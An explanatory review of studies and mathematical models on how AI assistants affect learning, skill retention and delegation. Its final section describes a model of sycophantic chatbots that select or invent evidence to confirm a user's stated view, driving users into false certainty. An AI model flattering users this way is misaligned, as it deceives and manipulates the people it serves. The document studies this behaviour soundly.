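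The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with only textbooks and notes, with GPT Base (which worked like ordinary ChatGPT) or with GPT Tutor. One practice problem asked for the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base would usually give an answer to a student who asked for one. GPT Tutor had hidden instructions to ask what the student had tried, give as small a hint as possible and never reveal the full solution. Teachers had also given it the correct answer and a list of likely mistakes. If a student thought the slope was 2, GPT Tutor could tell her to rearrange the equation before reading off the slope.

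| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

(The scores for the two GPT groups are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect.)

GPT Base lowered exam scores by 17% in relative terms, or 5.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 10 points. This is a fall of 0.19 standard deviations, close to the 0.20 that Liu and colleagues found in their larger experiment on fractions.

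GPT Tutor removed almost all of this loss, and the remaining 0.4 points could easily be chance. Students with GPT Tutor earned more than twice as many marks in practice as students with textbooks, but did no better in the exam. The margin of error rules out a benefit of more than about 2 points. A school that judged GPT Tutor by practice marks would greatly overestimate what students had learned from it.

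The students also misjudged how the tools affected their learning. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than usual, and those who used GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam results. Their opinions would have been a poor guide to which version was better for them, or whether either was better than a textbook.

### Wrong answers or lost effort?

GPT Tutor withheld answers, but it also had the correct ones, which GPT Base often lacked. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. Some students may have done badly in the exam because they had learned a wrong method from it.

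To check this, Bastani and colleagues looked at whether students did worse on exam problems when GPT Base tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. They found no reliable sign that its errors in reasoning carried over to the exam, and concluded that students had mainly used it as a "crutch". Their estimates leave more room for the errors than this suggests. Multiplying the estimated effect of each kind of error by how often GPT Base made it (42% for reasoning, 8% for arithmetic) splits the loss roughly like this:

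total loss (5.5 points) = loss with no errors (3.5) + reasoning errors (1.2) + arithmetic errors (0.8)

On these figures, errors account for more than a third of the loss, though every part of the split has a wide margin of error and the 3.5 points are not reliably different from zero. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so an ordinary assistant might now do less harm than GPT Base did. It might also do more, because copying from it would earn better marks.

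The evidence that students copied is stronger. GPT Base's arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much as its reasoning errors, although students who followed the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Students using GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages, learned over the four sessions to describe their own attempts, and spent 13% more time with it. This fits the idea that restoring effort removes the harm. For a cleaner test, researchers could give both versions the correct solutions and let only one reveal them.

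### A tutor for new material

A carefully designed AI tutor can benefit students. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports preliminary results from Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller's study of 194 students on a physics course for life scientists. One week, half the students worked at home with an AI tutor while the other half had a lesson in class. The next week they swapped, so differences in ability between the groups can't explain the results.

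Students averaged 4.4 on a test after working with the tutor and 3.6 after the class. According to Harvard, they learned about twice as much with the tutor, which implies that they started at about 2.8 and gained 1.6 points with the tutor and 0.8 in the class. The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems together and got feedback from an instructor, which usually works better than a lecture.

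Kestin gave the tutor the same feedback notes he planned to use in class, KQED reports, and instructed it to encourage students to try each problem before it revealed the answer. The experiment compared two complete teaching methods, so it can't show how much this instruction contributed to the result. Students with the tutor also worked at their own pace and got individual feedback, which the researchers think were its main advantages. To test the instruction itself, researchers would need a second tutor that gave the same explanations but revealed answers immediately.

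Kestin's students were learning the material for the first time, which may explain why they gained and the Turkish students did not. The Turkish students' teachers had already covered each topic, so the students mostly needed practice. The same difference may explain why Contractor and Reyes found a gain from ordinary ChatGPT, with no hints or safeguards. That gain was largest among middle-performing students.

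The measured benefit also depends on what the comparison group gets. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who received maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. A group with no help is easier to outperform than one with a textbook and notes, like the Turkish control group, or one taught Kestin's lesson.

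### Teaching people how to ask

Designing a tutor takes work. Kestin and Miller wrote instructions for each lesson, and the Turkish teachers listed mistakes for every problem. Training users without changing the assistant would take less work.

*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of students in a four-week statistics course at the University of Tehran. One group practised without a language model, another used one freely, and a third used the same model after training in how to learn from it. The training taught students to ask for reasoning before answers, request one step at a time and check the model's responses. Students took all the quizzes without help, as well as a final exam two weeks after the last quiz.

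| Unaided score | No model | Unrestricted use | Guided use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quiz | 50 | 57 | 73 |
| Final exam | 56 | 56 | 70 |

The guided group scored 14 points higher than the unrestricted group on the final exam, with a margin of error from 1 point lower to 29 points higher. The analysis included only 37 students, about a dozen per group, and the researchers had balanced the groups by hand instead of assigning students at random.

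The larger problem is that Amanlou and colleagues regrouped four students before looking at the scores. They counted two students with unrestricted access as guided because they had behaved as if trained, and two trained students as unrestricted because they had ignored the training. This still favours the guided group, because a student who asks for reasoning without being told to is probably keen. The researchers therefore present the results as associations. Comparing the groups as originally assigned would favour the guided group less but be easier to interpret.

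There was also no sign that unrestricted use did harm, since students in that group averaged the same on the exam as students with no model. But the study had so few students that it could have missed a moderate loss. All students also had to write out their final answers by hand, which may have made them think more about what they copied.

Training changed students' behaviour only modestly. In the groups as originally assigned, trained students followed an average of 3.2 of the six rules, compared with 2.4 for students who had never seen them. Even after the regrouping, guided students asked for step-by-step hints in only 41% of their practice sessions.

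Gerlich, whose survey linked heavier AI use to lower self-rated critical thinking, later ran an experiment on structured prompting, in which people follow a set procedure for questioning the assistant. *From Offloading to Engagement* (2026), a summary from the business school SBS, reports that the experiment had 150 participants in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and that experts rated the reasoning in 450 responses. Unguided AI use led people to offload more of their thinking without improving their reasoning, while structured prompting reduced offloading and raised the ratings. The summary gives no effect sizes.

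Participants in the guided condition had the AI while they worked, so the ratings measure assisted performance. A good prompting procedure may improve the model's reasoning, the person's or both. The finding about unguided use is more surprising, since one would expect an assistant to improve the answers even if its users had stopped thinking.

A small pilot suggests that such training may not improve critical thinking in general. In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026), 14 American undergraduates took a semester-long statistics course in which they first thought about a problem alone, then discussed it with ChatGPT, then reported what had changed in their thinking. They earned marks for how well they used ChatGPT. Their knowledge of statistics improved, but their scores on the Watson-Glaser critical thinking test did not change. They mostly used ChatGPT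 to confirm answers they already had. With no control group and so few students, the pilot can't rule out a modest benefit.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Outside education, most people use an assistant to reach a good decision. Designers who want them to think for themselves use cognitive forcing, adding a step that makes it harder to accept an AI's suggestion without thought. Suppose a vet is using an AI tool to read an X-ray of a dog's leg. The tool could prompt her for a diagnosis before showing its own, or make her wait half a minute for its advice while the X-ray is on the screen. It could also give a partial explanation, such as marking the area that matters and leaving her to work out what is wrong there.

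Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing of this kind in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) summarises their results as showing that forcing reduced overreliance on average, but mostly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also found that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

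De Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations in 2025. People worked through the missing reasoning when they felt able to, and otherwise accepted the AI's suggestion. This is a serious limitation, because a vet may skip the reasoning on difficult fractures, where she is least likely to notice a mistake, and work through it only on those she could have diagnosed alone, where she needs the least protection.

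For language models, the closest test of answering first is the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, where starting alone seemed to help only people who had enough time. The main practical objection to answering first is also the time it takes. A claims handler who makes 200 decisions a day and spends an extra 20 seconds on each loses more than an hour. De Jong points out that employers often adopt AI to save this kind of time, and that a company selling a slower tool may lose customers to a competitor whose tool doesn't have the extra step. Users' dislike of forcing makes this more likely.

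People may also get used to forcing. Someone who has to type a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may start typing the first thing that comes to mind. De Jong also suggests that professionals who reflect only when a tool prompts them may lose the habit of doing so unprompted, in which case forcing would itself cause a kind of deskilling. Nobody knows whether this happens, because researchers have mostly tested forcing in single sessions and measured the quality of decisions rather than what people could later do alone.

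### Who should prevent the harm

Liu and colleagues use the term "band-aids" for measures aimed at users, such as limits on use and Socratic assistants, which reply to questions with guiding questions. They argue that people will still be tempted to offload work as long as a capable assistant will do it, so developers need to build systems that serve people's long-term abilities as well as their immediate satisfaction. They also call it an open question whether a Socratic assistant could keep the benefits of help without the loss of persistence.

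In the Turkish experiment, a page of instructions to GPT-4 removed nearly all the estimated loss, which is evidence against dismissing such measures. But a teacher and another member of staff were in the room to make sure students used nothing else. At home, a student who is tired of hints can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab. Liu and colleagues are probably right that a tutor can't protect people who don't want to use it, but the same objection applies when one developer redesigns its assistant and others don't.

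The opposing view is that adults may decide for themselves which efforts are worth making. A woman who asks an assistant to word a complaint to her landlord may not want to get better at writing complaints, and answering her with guiding questions would be paternalistic. De Jong sees a similar difficulty with professionals. Delaying advice can help a novice learn, but an expert who can already judge the advice will find the delay tedious and may feel insulted. A system could adapt to each user's skill, but it would have to assess that skill, which gives users less say over their own development.

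Much of this disagreement disappears if people choose the restriction themselves. A student who asks an assistant to give her only hints until her exam is exercising her autonomy, and an assistant that gives her an answer as soon as she asks for one may not be respecting it. It is harder to decide how an assistant should act when people have never said what they want.

The companies' own documents deal with these cases differently. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier edition, said that models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models should follow instructions even when some people might disagree with the result, because "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". Both statements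 favour giving the tenant her letter.

A student who asks for an answer but needs to learn the method is a harder case. In the October edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) said its goal was to create models that are "useful, safe, and aligned with the needs of users ...". That goal alone doesn't determine whether an assistant should put the student's request or her need to learn first.

Anthropic's equivalent, Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's constitution*, addresses reliance on Claude directly, treating it as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may want only the code, but someone who has said they want to get better at programming should get help with that. The test is sensible but often difficult to apply. On reflection, the student with twenty algebra problems would probably want to be ready for her exam in June. But an assistant can't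 tell that there is an exam from a message that contains only an equation and the word "solve".

Users can turn on a study mode to get hints and step-by-step guidance. OpenAI introduced one for ChatGPT in July 2025. Amanlou and colleagues write that controlled classroom evidence on whether such guidance improves unaided work remains limited, so the evidence for study modes comes mainly from experiments with other tools. One of these, GPT Tutor, did not give users full answers. The fraction tutor that Maier and colleagues tested is a closer match because it gave full answers on request. Its users did better on their own if they had received feedback on how much help they were taking. A trial of a study mode would need to keep the ordinary chatbot available and count how often students switched back to it the night before homework was due.

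## Models of skill and delegation in one person

A student who switches from study mode back to the ordinary chatbot gets a better mark on that night's assignment but less practice. The next assignment is harder for her as a result, which makes the chatbot even more appealing. Experiments have been too short to show the long-term effects of this loop, so several researchers have modelled it with equations and worked out the consequences. These stylised models are deliberately simplified to isolate a mechanism, and they do not forecast what will happen to anyone.

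*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models one learner working through a long series of similar tasks, such as weekly algebra problems. She does some herself, hands the rest to an AI, and gets feedback on all of them.

### Skill and delegation as equations

Two numbers describe the learner. Her skill, θ (theta), runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Her delegation, p, is the share of tasks she hands over. The AI has a fixed skill of its own, θa. Poor work has a cost, or loss, equal to (1 − skill)², so a learner with a skill of 0.4 has a loss of 0.36 on the tasks she does herself. Her average loss over all her tasks is:

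loss = (1−p)(1−θ)² + p(1−θa)²

Skill changes for two reasons. On the tasks she does herself, she learns from her mistakes, and she learns more when she is further from perfect. On the tasks she delegates, she forgets, and she loses more when she has more skill to lose. Together these give:

dθ/dt = θ(1−θ)[(1−p)(1−θ) − Δpθ]

The left side is the rate at which skill changes. In the square brackets, (1−p)(1−θ) is learning and Δpθ is forgetting, where Δ (delta) sets how strong forgetting is relative to learning. The factor θ(1−θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all change near either end.

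Delegation follows results:

dp/dt = κp(1−p)[(1−θ)² − (1−θa)²]

The bracket is her loss minus the AI's, so she delegates more when the AI does better and less when she does better. κ (kappa) sets how quickly she adjusts. The factor p(1−p) keeps delegation between 0 and 1, but it also means that someone who delegates nothing never starts, however good the AI is.

This learner doesn't look ahead, and she values her skill only for the results it brings. In the general version of the model, skill drifts towards a default level without practice. Huang and Vishnoi set this level to zero to simplify the analysis, so a skill of zero need not mean total ignorance.

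### When delegation stays the same

Suppose a teacher fixes the share of tasks that the learner may delegate. Her skill stops changing when learning and forgetting balance, so that (1−p)(1−θ) = Δpθ. Solving for θ gives a single resting point:

θ = (1−p)/(1−p+Δp)

With Δ = 2, moderate delegation lowers a learner's skill but doesn't destroy it. A learner who always delegates 10% of her tasks settles at a skill of 0.82, and one who always delegates 30% settles at 0.54. Her starting skill doesn't affect where she settles, because skill rises whenever it is below that level and falls whenever it is above.

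### When delegation follows results

If a learner can adjust how much she delegates, there are two stable states: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. Huang and Vishnoi prove that almost every learner who starts between them ends up at one of the two.

There is also a point between them where nothing changes, called a saddle because it resembles a mountain pass. There she is exactly as good as the AI, so she has no reason to change her delegation, and her practice exactly makes up for her forgetting:

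θ = θa, p = (1−θa)/(1−θa+Δθa)

For an AI with a skill of 0.5 and Δ = 2, the saddle is an unstable equilibrium at a user skill of 0.5 and a delegation of 1/3. If the user's skill falls slightly below 0.5, she delegates more, practises less and loses more skill, whereas if it rises slightly above, she delegates less and keeps improving.

On a graph of delegation against skill, a dividing curve runs through the saddle point. Learners who start above the curve lose their skill, and those who start below it reach full skill. The curve slopes upwards, so the less skill learners start with, the less they can delegate at the start without losing it. No learner crosses the curve, because only one path leads from each point on the graph.

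For example, take κ = 3 and two learners who both start with a skill of 0.4, when the AI's is 0.5. One delegates 10% of her tasks at first and the other 30%. At a skill of 0.4, the dividing curve is at about 24%, so they start on opposite sides of it. Solving the equations numerically gives these paths, with a learner who has no AI for comparison. (The units of time are arbitrary.)

| Time | Skill, no AI | Skill, starting at 10% | Delegation | Skill, starting at 30% | Delegation |
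|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 10% | 0.40 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 11% | 0.43 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.35 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.86 | under 1% | 0.11 | over 99% |

The learner who starts at 10% delegates slightly more at first, because the AI is better than she is. She overtakes it soon after time 1 and then gradually stops using it. The learner who starts at 30% also improves for a while, but her delegation grows too fast. When it reaches about 40%, she begins to forget faster than she learns, and her skill falls. If a teacher had held her delegation at 30%, her skill would have settled at 0.54, above the AI's.

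Skilled people can also end up delegating more. Someone with a skill of 0.7 who delegates 80% of her tasks, perhaps out of habit, is better than this AI and so has reason to cut back. But her skill falls below the AI's before she has cut back enough, and from then on she delegates more.

### Why her results give no warning

Delegating 30% of her tasks cuts the learner's initial loss from 0.36 to 0.327. This advantage over working alone lasts only until about time 0.26, because she would have improved faster without the AI. But she sees only her own results, not how she would have done without it. Her loss falls to about 0.29, rises slowly to 0.31, and then falls towards the AI's 0.25, so she never does worse than on the first day.

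By time 10 her loss is about 0.25, compared with 0.01 without the AI. A teacher who saw only her homework would think she had improved, although she had lost nearly three quarters of her original skill.

Huang and Vishnoi prove a general version of this. If a learner starts out worse than the AI and delegates anything, she eventually starts doing worse than she would have done alone, and this remains true from then on. The shortfall begins no later than the point when she would have matched the AI by working alone. It then fades for learners who reach full skill but is permanent for those who lose their skill.

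The proof depends on the assumption that anyone who practises alone approaches a skill of 1, and so eventually overtakes any AI whose skill is below 1. If an AI is better than any person can become, the learner may still lose her skill, but her results need not suffer while the AI is available. An accountant who has forgotten long division but uses a calculator is roughly in this position.

### Why better AI enlarges the low-skill region

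A better AI gives the learner more reason to delegate, and she has to become more skilled before she has reason to stop. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the dividing curve never moves up when the AI's skill rises. In their comparison of two initially identical learners with different AIs, the one with the better AI delegates at least as much as the other at every later time and is never more skilled. So a learner who would lose her skill with the weaker AI would also lose it with a better one.

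Suppose the AI's skill is 0.7 instead of 0.5. For a learner with a skill of 0.4, the dividing curve drops from about 24% delegation to about 5%. The learner who started at 10% delegation reached full skill with the weaker AI, but she loses her skill with the stronger one. Her skill peaks at about 0.54, which is above the weaker AI's skill but below the stronger one's. Anyone who delegates at all would lose their skill if the AI were good enough, even if it weren't perfect.

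Early gains can also last longer when the AI is better. If the learner starts at a skill of 0.4 and works alone, she needs 0.7 units of time to match an AI with a skill of 0.5, 2.9 units to match one at 0.7 and 10.9 units to match one at 0.9. These times are upper limits on how long the AI can keep her ahead of where she would have been without it.

A larger low-skill region on the graph doesn't necessarily mean that more people lose their skills, because that also depends on where people start and what they believe about the AI. If they overrate the AI, the curve moves down just as it would if the AI had improved.

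Some changes move the curve back up. A learner who is less skilled than the AI does better if she adjusts her delegation slowly. With κ = 0.3 instead of 3, the learner who started at 30% overtakes the AI before her delegation has grown much, and goes on to full skill. She would also be safe if delegating a task felt like an extra loss of 0.11 to her, because the AI would then seem no better than she was at the start. A teacher could have the same effect by catching 44% of AI-written answers and doubling the loss on those caught from 0.25 to 0.5.

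### When people learn from the AI's answers

So far the learner gains nothing from a task she delegates, but a student who reads the AI's solution may learn from it. Huang and Vishnoi add a term that pulls her skill towards the AI's:

dθ/dt = θ(1−θ)[(1−p)(1−θ) + p(β(θa−θ) − Δθ)]

β (beta) measures how much she learns from the AI's answers. A learner who delegates everything now settles at a skill of βθa/(β+Δ) instead of zero. With β = 2, Δ = 2 and an AI at 0.5, that is 0.25.

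This is still a loss for someone who starts at 0.4, but a gain for a beginner who starts at 0.1, so "low-skill" describes the skill level a person ends up at and doesn't necessarily imply harm. Similarly, Contractor and Reyes found that students learned more about unfamiliar subjects with ChatGPT than without it. But because forgetting never stops, a learner who delegates everything always ends up less skilled than the AI.

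The saddle stays where it was because the new term is zero when the learner and the AI are equally good, but the rest of the dividing curve shifts. The new term also makes someone more skilled than the AI get worse by studying its answers, in addition to what she forgets. This is odd, because reading a mediocre solution doesn't usually make a good mathematician worse at mathematics.

### How hard it is to recover

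Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a harsher conclusion with a similar model, in which lost skill is almost impossible to regain. In the same symbols as before, their equation for skill is:

dθ/dt = r(θ+ε)(1−θ)(1−p) − fθp

Here r is the speed of learning, f is the speed of forgetting and ε is a small number, usually 0.01. Because the equation multiplies learning by existing skill, people with almost no skill learn almost nothing from practice. Park and colleagues justify this by noting that nobody can learn calculus without algebra.

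With r = 0.05, someone with no skill who gives up AI completely begins to recover at a rate of 0.0005 per unit of time, but recovery speeds up as skill returns. Solving Park and colleagues' equation exactly gives about 92 units to regain half of full skill. They estimate about 2,000 units and write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover, though another part of their paper gives a recovery time of 78 units.

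Losing the skill takes nearly as long. With f = 0.05, which is within the tested range, full delegation takes about 88 units to reduce skill from 0.8 to 0.01. Without the multiplication, people would regain half of full skill in about 14 units. The multiplication therefore slows recovery greatly, but not so much that a decade of loss would take centuries to reverse. In both models, the greater obstacle to recovery is that people have to stop delegating first, and they have little reason to while the AI does better than they do.

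The paper's title refers to a sudden collapse in skill as AI improves. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps and repeated this 50 times for each level of AI skill. In these simulations, people also delegate more when others do.

| AI skill | Average human skill at the end |
|---|---|
| below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the equations, full skill without delegation remains stable until the AI's skill reaches 1, so there is no threshold at 0.85. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to random fluctuations that push people across the dividing curve. Starting skill probably matters too. Everyone in the simulation begins with a skill of about 0.8, so the collapse comes just after the AI becomes better than they are. If people started with less skill, the collapse might come at a lower threshold.

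Requiring people to do some tasks without AI helps, but less than the paper's summary suggests. With an AI at 0.9, average skill ends at 0.16 without a requirement, 0.31 if people must do 20% of tasks alone, and 0.53 if they must do 40%. The paper says the 20% rule preserves 92% more capability, which is correct relative to having no requirement, but people under that rule still lose more than half of their initial skill.

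Huang and Vishnoi's equations also imply that a small amount of compulsory practice may not prevent low skill. With Δ = 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, a learner who has to do 20% of her tasks alone can still fall to a skill of 0.11. If she has to do more than two thirds of them alone, the low-skill outcome disappears, because she ends up more skilled than the AI even if she delegates as much as she can.

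People might also use the time they save to practise something else. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills and found that average skill rose modestly if people delegated one and put all the time they saved into the other. The benefit lasted only while the AI was bad at the second skill, and people lost both skills once it was good at both.

### AI that sometimes fails

An AI that does three quarters of its tasks perfectly and fails completely on the rest has an average loss of 0.25, and so does an AI that does every task with a skill of 0.5. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, both lead to the same delegation because only the average loss affects it, but they are very different for a worker who has to take over when the AI fails.

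Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, separate an AI's capability, or how well it does when it works, from its reliability, or how often it works. In their model, a firm decides how much of the work to route through the worker, a share called engagement (h). If the worker is less skilled than the AI, then over one period:

change in skill = φhπ(1−π)(θa−θ) − γ(1−h)(1−π)(θa−θ)

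Here π is the probability that the AI fails, φ is the speed of learning, and γ is the speed of forgetting. Learning depends on π(1−π), which is greatest when the AI fails half the time. The reasoning is that people have nothing to learn from an AI that never works, and get no practice at taking over if it never fails.

Skill holds steady when h, the share of the work in which the firm keeps the worker engaged, equals γ/(φπ+γ), where π is the AI's failure rate. With the paper's example values of φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, that share is 55% if the AI fails half the time, 86% if it fails one time in ten and 98% if it fails one time in a hundred. The formula expresses Bainbridge's paradox that a more reliable system needs more deliberate practice to keep its operators competent.

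But the numbers depend heavily on how people learn, and Singh and colleagues give a general formula for other patterns of learning. If people learn only when the AI functions, they need 38% engagement however reliable the AI is, and the paradox disappears. The paper also finds that firms competing for workers may engage them most when reliability is intermediate, but this result weakens or disappears if people learn only when the AI functions or only when it fails.

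In the simulations by Park and colleagues, people learn only when they work without AI, so the more often the AI fails, the more skill they end up with. With an AI at 0.9, average skill ended at 0.13 if the AI never failed and 0.35 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time, the highest failure rate they tested.

The models also make opposite predictions about who loses skill fastest. In the model by Singh and colleagues, forgetting is proportional to the gap between the worker and the AI. With an AI at 0.5 and no engagement, a worker at 0.2 loses three times as much skill as a worker at 0.4. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, with full delegation, a person at 0.4 loses skill three times as fast as a person at 0.2. Each result follows from the model's chosen formula for forgetting, so neither is evidence about whether novices or experienced workers are more at risk.

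The firm in Singh and colleagues' model looks ahead, unlike the learner in Huang and Vishnoi's, but only to protect its profits. If its workers can't leave, it engages the least skilled most, because they are the cheapest to bring up to a useful standard for when the AI fails. If they can leave, it may instead engage the most skilled of those who are still worse than the AI, because they value jobs that build their skills. Singh and colleagues also describe a model by Caosun and Aral in which a decision-maker who looks ahead still rationally adopts AI and accepts the eventual loss of skill.

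### Whether a person and an AI can outperform both

In Huang and Vishnoi's main model, either the person or the AI does each task, so the two never improve each other's work. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, examined whether a person and an AI could do better together than either could alone. They simulated 1,000 people with six skills each, who learned about 48 times faster on their own than with AI.

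In 2,640 combinations of the simulation's settings, people with AI never outperformed the better of the person alone and the AI alone, even when nobody forgot anything. The simulation's rules guarantee this, because when someone uses the AI, the result is only as good as the AI's own work, and an average of the person's results and the AI's can't be higher than the better of them.

Di Santi and Florida recognised this and added a term for collaboration:

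assisted performance = AI performance + a × human performance × AI performance

If a person scores 0.6, the AI scores 0.7 and a is 0.25, they score 0.805 together. With this term, the person and AI together outperformed either one alone in 556 of 1,215 runs. The simulation can't show whether real collaboration works like this, because the benefit comes from the added term.

No successful run had an AI with a reliability of 0.9. The paper's explanation is that a stronger AI is harder to beat. But the formula raises assisted performance by the same proportion whatever the AI's level, so something else in the simulation, such as a cap on performance, must also matter.

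The simulation also suggests that measuring skill decline too late can miss it. Simulated people who delegated everything ended with very little skill, yet their measured rate of decline was close to zero, like everyone else's. Di Santi and Florida measured this rate near the end of each run, when the skill had probably already gone. Researchers who first tested people after years of heavy AI use could also miss the decline and wrongly conclude that AI was doing no harm.

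### Proofs, simulations and assumptions

Proofs about these models show what follows from their equations, and simulations show how the models behave under the settings the researchers tried. Only data about people can show whether they learn and delegate as the equations assume.

| Conclusion | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delegation leads to one level of skill, and adaptive delegation to one of two | Huang and Vishnoi | Proof |
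| Better AI enlarges the low-skill region | Huang and Vishnoi | Proof |
| Learners who start below the AI eventually do worse than they would have done alone | Huang and Vishnoi | Proof, assuming that practice alone can take anyone past the AI |
| Two outcomes remain when delegation is noisy or people have several skills | Huang and Vishnoi | Simulation |
| Two outcomes remain when people learn from the AI | Huang and Vishnoi | Algebra for the resting points, simulation for the rest |
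| Skill collapses when AI skill reaches about 0.85 | Park and colleagues | Simulation |
| People with almost no skill recover slowly | Park and colleagues | Assumption that learning depends on existing skill |
| Learning peaks when AI is moderately reliable | Singh and colleagues | Assumption |
| Worker mobility can change which workers a firm engages most | Singh and colleagues | Proof, for two periods and particular wage patterns |
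| People with AI can't outperform the better of the two | Di Santi and Florida | Simulation, but the rule for assisted work guarantees it |

The tipping point depends on fewer assumptions than the slow recovery does. Removing the factor θ(1−θ) from Huang and Vishnoi's equation for skill changes how fast people learn and forget, but leaves both stable resting points and the saddle in place. These come from the terms in the two square brackets, which describe people delegating more when the AI does better and losing skill when they delegate. If people kept their delegation fixed, as a student might by always doing the first half of her homework alone, there would be no tipping point.

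## Models of belief and checking

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the learner sees how well the AI did on every task she delegates. Real users seldom find out unless they check, so they delegate according to what they believe about the assistant. They also ask it about the world, and its answers can influence their other beliefs. Several researchers have modelled how these beliefs develop, in one person and in groups.

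### An agreeable bot and a careful reasoner

The Human Line Project, a support group, has recorded almost 300 cases of people becoming dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. Many commentators blame flattery, which also makes people more willing to use an assistant again. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model to test whether flattery could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly.

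In one version of their example, a user wonders whether a vaccine is dangerous and talks to a bot about it. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states a view, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The bot looks at two pieces of evidence, such as two news reports.
3. The bot mentions one of them. In an impartial round, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. In a flattering round, it gives whatever evidence would most strengthen the view she has just stated, and invents some if necessary.
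4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is always impartial.

The vaccine is in fact safe. When a vaccine is safe, each report is reassuring with probability 3/5 and alarming with probability 2/5, and when it is dangerous these are reversed. The user starts at 50%. Suppose she says she is worried, and the bot tells her about a severe allergic reaction. Her belief that the vaccine is dangerous becomes:

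(0.50 × 3/5) ÷ (0.50 × 3/5 + 0.50 × 2/5) = 0.60

If she voices her worry again and gets a second alarming report, it becomes:

(0.60 × 3/5) ÷ (0.60 × 3/5 + 0.40 × 2/5) = 0.69

Each alarming report multiplies her odds that the vaccine is dangerous by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more alarming reports than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure that it is dangerous. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

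An impartial bot rarely convinces a user that a safe vaccine is dangerous, because most of its reports are reassuring. With a flattering bot, the more worried she is, the more often she says so, and the more often the bot gives her a reason to worry. The bot has no aim of convincing her of anything. If she starts by saying the vaccine is safe, the same process can make her just as sure of the truth, with no better justification.

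Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven flattery rates. Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot and reliably more common with one that flattered in only 10% of rounds. When the bot always flattered, half the simulated users spiralled. A bot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's view, also caused spirals, but fewer than the flattering bot at every rate.

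The model is simple enough to solve exactly if conversations can go on for ever. This gives the share of users who ever become 99% sure of the falsehood:

| How often the bot flatters | Bot may invent evidence | Bot must tell the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% of rounds | 3% | 1.3% |
| 50% of rounds | 31% | 6% |
| Always | 50% | 15% |

The limit of 100 rounds makes the rates somewhat lower where spirals develop slowly. In this model, any amount of flattery raises the risk. The later mathematical model in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) instead has a critical threshold beyond which flattery amplifies the user's existing beliefs.

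### Truthful bots and warned users

The last column of the table describes a bot that can't lie but can choose which of its two true reports to mention. At least one of the two is alarming with probability 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, so the bot can give an alarming report to a user who says she is worried 64% of the time. An impartial bot would give her one only 40% of the time.

At first, her own statements limit how far the bot can mislead her. When she is 50% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she is as likely to say it is safe as to say it is dangerous, and when she says it is safe, the bot nearly always has a reassuring report to offer. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the danger, a truthful bot that always flatters is more likely to increase her certainty than to reduce it. Three alarming reports in a row would take her past that point, from 50% to 77%. Fact-checking an assistant's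 claims therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the assistant can strengthen a user's mistaken belief with true claims alone.

Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the bot may flatter. At first she considers every flattery rate equally likely, and she updates her estimate of it along with her belief about the vaccine. If the bot flatters most of the time, she soon notices that it agrees with whatever she says, and stops learning from it. Spirals were much rarer for her than for the naive user. With a bot that could lie, they were more common than with an impartial bot at flattery rates of 10–50%, and became less frequent at rates of 60% and above. With a truthful bot, they were more common than with an impartial bot at rates of 20% and above. The truthful bot was more dangerous for this user, probably because a run of selected facts looks more like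 ordinary news than a run of made-up claims does.

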